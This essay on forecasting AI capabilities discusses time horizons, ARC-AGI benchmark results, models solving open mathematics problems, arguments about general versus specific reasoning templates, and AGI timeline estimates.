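A model's time horizon could grow because it carries out its existing templates more reliably, without gaining a new kind of ability. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. To succeed half the time at a 60-minute task, it needs a failure rate of no more than about 1.15% per minute. For a 16-hour task, the rate has to fall to about 0.07%. Ruthenis might reply that greater reliability only hides the problem for longer, but a forecaster who expected models to keep failing at long tasks would still have been wrong.

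*A Bear Case* makes no forecast about the ARC tests, but it describes game-playing agents that get stuck in loops. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, came out in the same month as the post. The leading models scored in the low single digits at first, and the best verified result passed 50% by the end of 2025. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) put the best model at about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5*.

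*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that on one day in September, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its test. The second one used features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on while it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models. The same weights scored 37 points higher when software helped the model keep track of a game, so a forecast of what GPT-6 Astra can do has to specify the software as well as the model.

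### The exception for mathematics

Ruthenis made one exception. He wrote that if mathematics were solved, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He didn't expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics.

He also didn't define "solved", and early successes were easy to discount. After models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that they had become more reliable without necessarily gaining a new capability. Earlier systems could already solve problems nearly as hard as those the new models solved, and the new models failed to solve the hardest problem.

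Later results are harder to dismiss. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes a general-purpose OpenAI model that reportedly disproved, on its own, the mathematician Paul Erdős's belief about which arrangement was optimal. People had tried the problem and failed, and the model succeeded by going against the expected answer. It can't have retrieved a stored answer, but it could have combined stored methods in a new way. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI then used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems on which the main results had not improved for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000.

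OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve. A forecaster should expect it to solve the next similar problem if it tried 10 in total, but if it tried 1,000, its success rate was 1% and each solution cost up to $200,000 when failed attempts are included. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 avoided this uncertainty by fixing the number of questions in advance. It gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

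It is also unclear when the ability appeared. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes an observer who notes that two other models have since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Zvi adds that the main obstacle is often just asking the right question. This partly supports Ruthenis, who had predicted that reports of autonomous discovery would prove misleading or selective because people would contribute most of the discovery by choosing a promising problem. But choosing a famous open problem helps a model much less than choosing one with a known easy solution.

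Ruthenis's narrower claim has held up better. He argued that a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a conjecture is useful or a subproblem is worth pursuing, so training would teach models to prove things but not to decide what to prove. In these cases, people mostly still chose the questions. Such forecasts aren't simple to score, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's earlier prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided over the summer that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found it ambiguous.

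Ruthenis returned to the subject after Claude 4 came out, in reply to a researcher who had found it useful for turning a rough intuition into a proof. The researcher said models could handle finer ideas than before but still had a limit, much as image generators once failed to draw two people correctly and now fail only with crowds. Ruthenis said he would have expected this kind of improvement. He would be concerned by rapid growth in a model's ability to produce and modify new ideas by itself, but he saw only an occasional good idea, usually after the researcher had done 90% of the work. He accepted that his view of how ideas grow in complexity might be wrong, in which case models could be superhuman at generating them by 2030. By his own standard, the mathematical results of 2026 should count as some evidence that models can produce new ideas, although they don't clearly meet his exception.

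### Wider coverage or greater generality

Both views can explain these successes. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the systems still mostly reuse techniques from the existing literature, even though many have had no special mathematical training. A model that has learned every published technique could solve a problem that no person has solved, simply because no person knows all of them. It would still need to recognise which techniques fit and how to combine them, and those abilities may themselves be general.

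The ARC results are ambiguous in the same way. Once a new kind of game is public, developers can widen coverage by practising on the published examples and generating many more like them, but they can also build models that are better at exploring any unfamiliar game. Suppose someone thought GPT-6 Astra had an 80% chance of succeeding if models had general templates and a 60% chance if they had only specific ones. If they considered the two equally likely beforehand, its success would raise their probability of general templates from 50% to only 57%, by Bayes' rule.

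A model's first results on a new kind of task are more informative, because developers haven't had time to train for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original ARC puzzles, and its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The model's success at finding rules in grids didn't carry over to games, but the games also require memory, exploration and sensible actions, so the failure doesn't show that it lacked a general way to infer rules. Still, a forecaster who used the puzzle score to predict performance on the games would have been badly wrong in March, and a forecast based on the March score would have been wrong by September.

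### Generality and AI timelines

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post, argues that this dispute matters for predicting when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The post raises three possibilities: language models can't reason carefully in new situations, larger models won't fix this, and outside tools and supporting software won't either. If all three are true, it argues, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough, and extending current trends will make it seem closer than it is. If any of them is false, models that can do an AI researcher's work become much more plausible, and they could speed up further progress.

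The post's author gave current methods a 65% chance of eventually doing original AI research. Their main evidence of a limit was that models failed at planning puzzles with renamed actions. They also considered that such failures might come from unreliability, since a model with a 5% chance of error at each step will fail at a 15-step plan more than half the time. Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on those puzzles, and the author moved substantially towards the view that language models can reason generally.

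How much evidence of general templates should change a forecast depends on how likely the predicted outcome is without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40% if language models have general templates and 10% if they don't. If the forecaster thinks general templates are 50% likely, the overall forecast is 25%. Strong evidence that raises the 50% to 91% brings the forecast to 37%. But if the forecaster thinks AGI is 30% likely even without general templates, the same evidence raises the forecast only from 35% to 39%.

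That second number might not be low, for several reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm, because some paradigm shifts are smaller than others. The transformer dates from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022, and models trained to reason at length from 2024, so a change on the scale of the last two could come within a few years. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expected language models to help find better designs even if they never became AGI. Another commenter thought that a missing ingredient makes timelines less certain, not just longer, since a small system that had it might overtake the large ones. Ruthenis himself expected the remaining insights to take only 5 to 15 years.

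### From benchmarks to real work

Ruthenis complained that the environments in METR's tasks are unrealistically clean, because the correct solution is the easiest path and little can go wrong. Real work often depends on facts nobody has written down, such as why one customer's invoices follow different rules.

Another commenter on *A Bear Case* suggested that which long tasks this affects depends on what would happen if an equally capable stranger took over halfway through. If the stranger could continue after a short conversation and a look at the notes, the task is a series of short ones, and models may do it well however long it is. If the stranger would need weeks to understand the situation, the commenter expected models to struggle, because the necessary knowledge isn't on the internet and has to fit into the model's context. Models could therefore do well on one task that takes a person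 16 hours and badly on another. Ruthenis doubted that many long tasks are so easy to hand over, and pointed out that a worker may not know in advance which details the next stage will need.

Benchmarks also become less useful when companies train models on problems that resemble the test. Scores can then rise without the models getting better at the work the test is supposed to represent, just as coaching for an IQ test raises the score more than the intelligence. Personal impressions are unreliable too. Ruthenis thinks models seem cleverer than they are when their answers are vague enough for the reader to supply a sensible meaning.

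Better tests would look more like work. One commenter proposed having models play new computer games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelance websites, or enrol in remote university courses. A METR researcher replied that they would very much like to measure the first two. The researcher who discussed Claude 4 with Ruthenis did a simple version of this by trying models on the same kind of mathematical work every few months. From 2022 to 2024, the models only wasted the researcher's time with false proofs. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about the researcher's notes, and Claude 4 could sometimes supply the next step or two of an argument. This is one person's experience, but it covers a real task over several generations of models.

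### Strategies, training and execution

General templates would be most useful to a forecaster who knew which ones a task needs. Suppose the task is to move a company's payroll to new software. A capable worker would run the old and new systems side by side, look for payments that differ, trace each difference to a rule and keep a record of the exceptions. A forecaster could test whether the model uses that strategy in other work, such as replacing a hospital's booking system. This test is more specific than asking whether the model is good at programming, and it doesn't require the model to have been trained on payroll.

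The forecaster would then ask whether training favours the strategy. Reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests will strengthen a model's habit of comparing expected and actual results. It may not strengthen the habit of asking why an odd rule exists, because no program can easily check whether the question was worthwhile. It could even discourage such questions, as it discouraged backtracking in the logic-puzzle experiments. Changes in a company's training could therefore alter the forecast before any benchmark score changed.

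Finally, the forecaster needs to estimate how reliably the model carries out the strategy, because even rare errors can ruin a job with hundreds of steps. Models can catch and correct some of their errors, so the forecaster should measure reliability on shorter versions of the job, with the same software and tools the company will use.

A forecast based on a model's strategies takes far more effort than reading a capability index. To test whether the extra effort improves accuracy, forecasters could make both kinds of prediction for a set of tasks chosen in advance and compare them with the results. If the strategy-based forecasts were no more accurate, there would be little practical reason to identify a model's templates before predicting what it can do.
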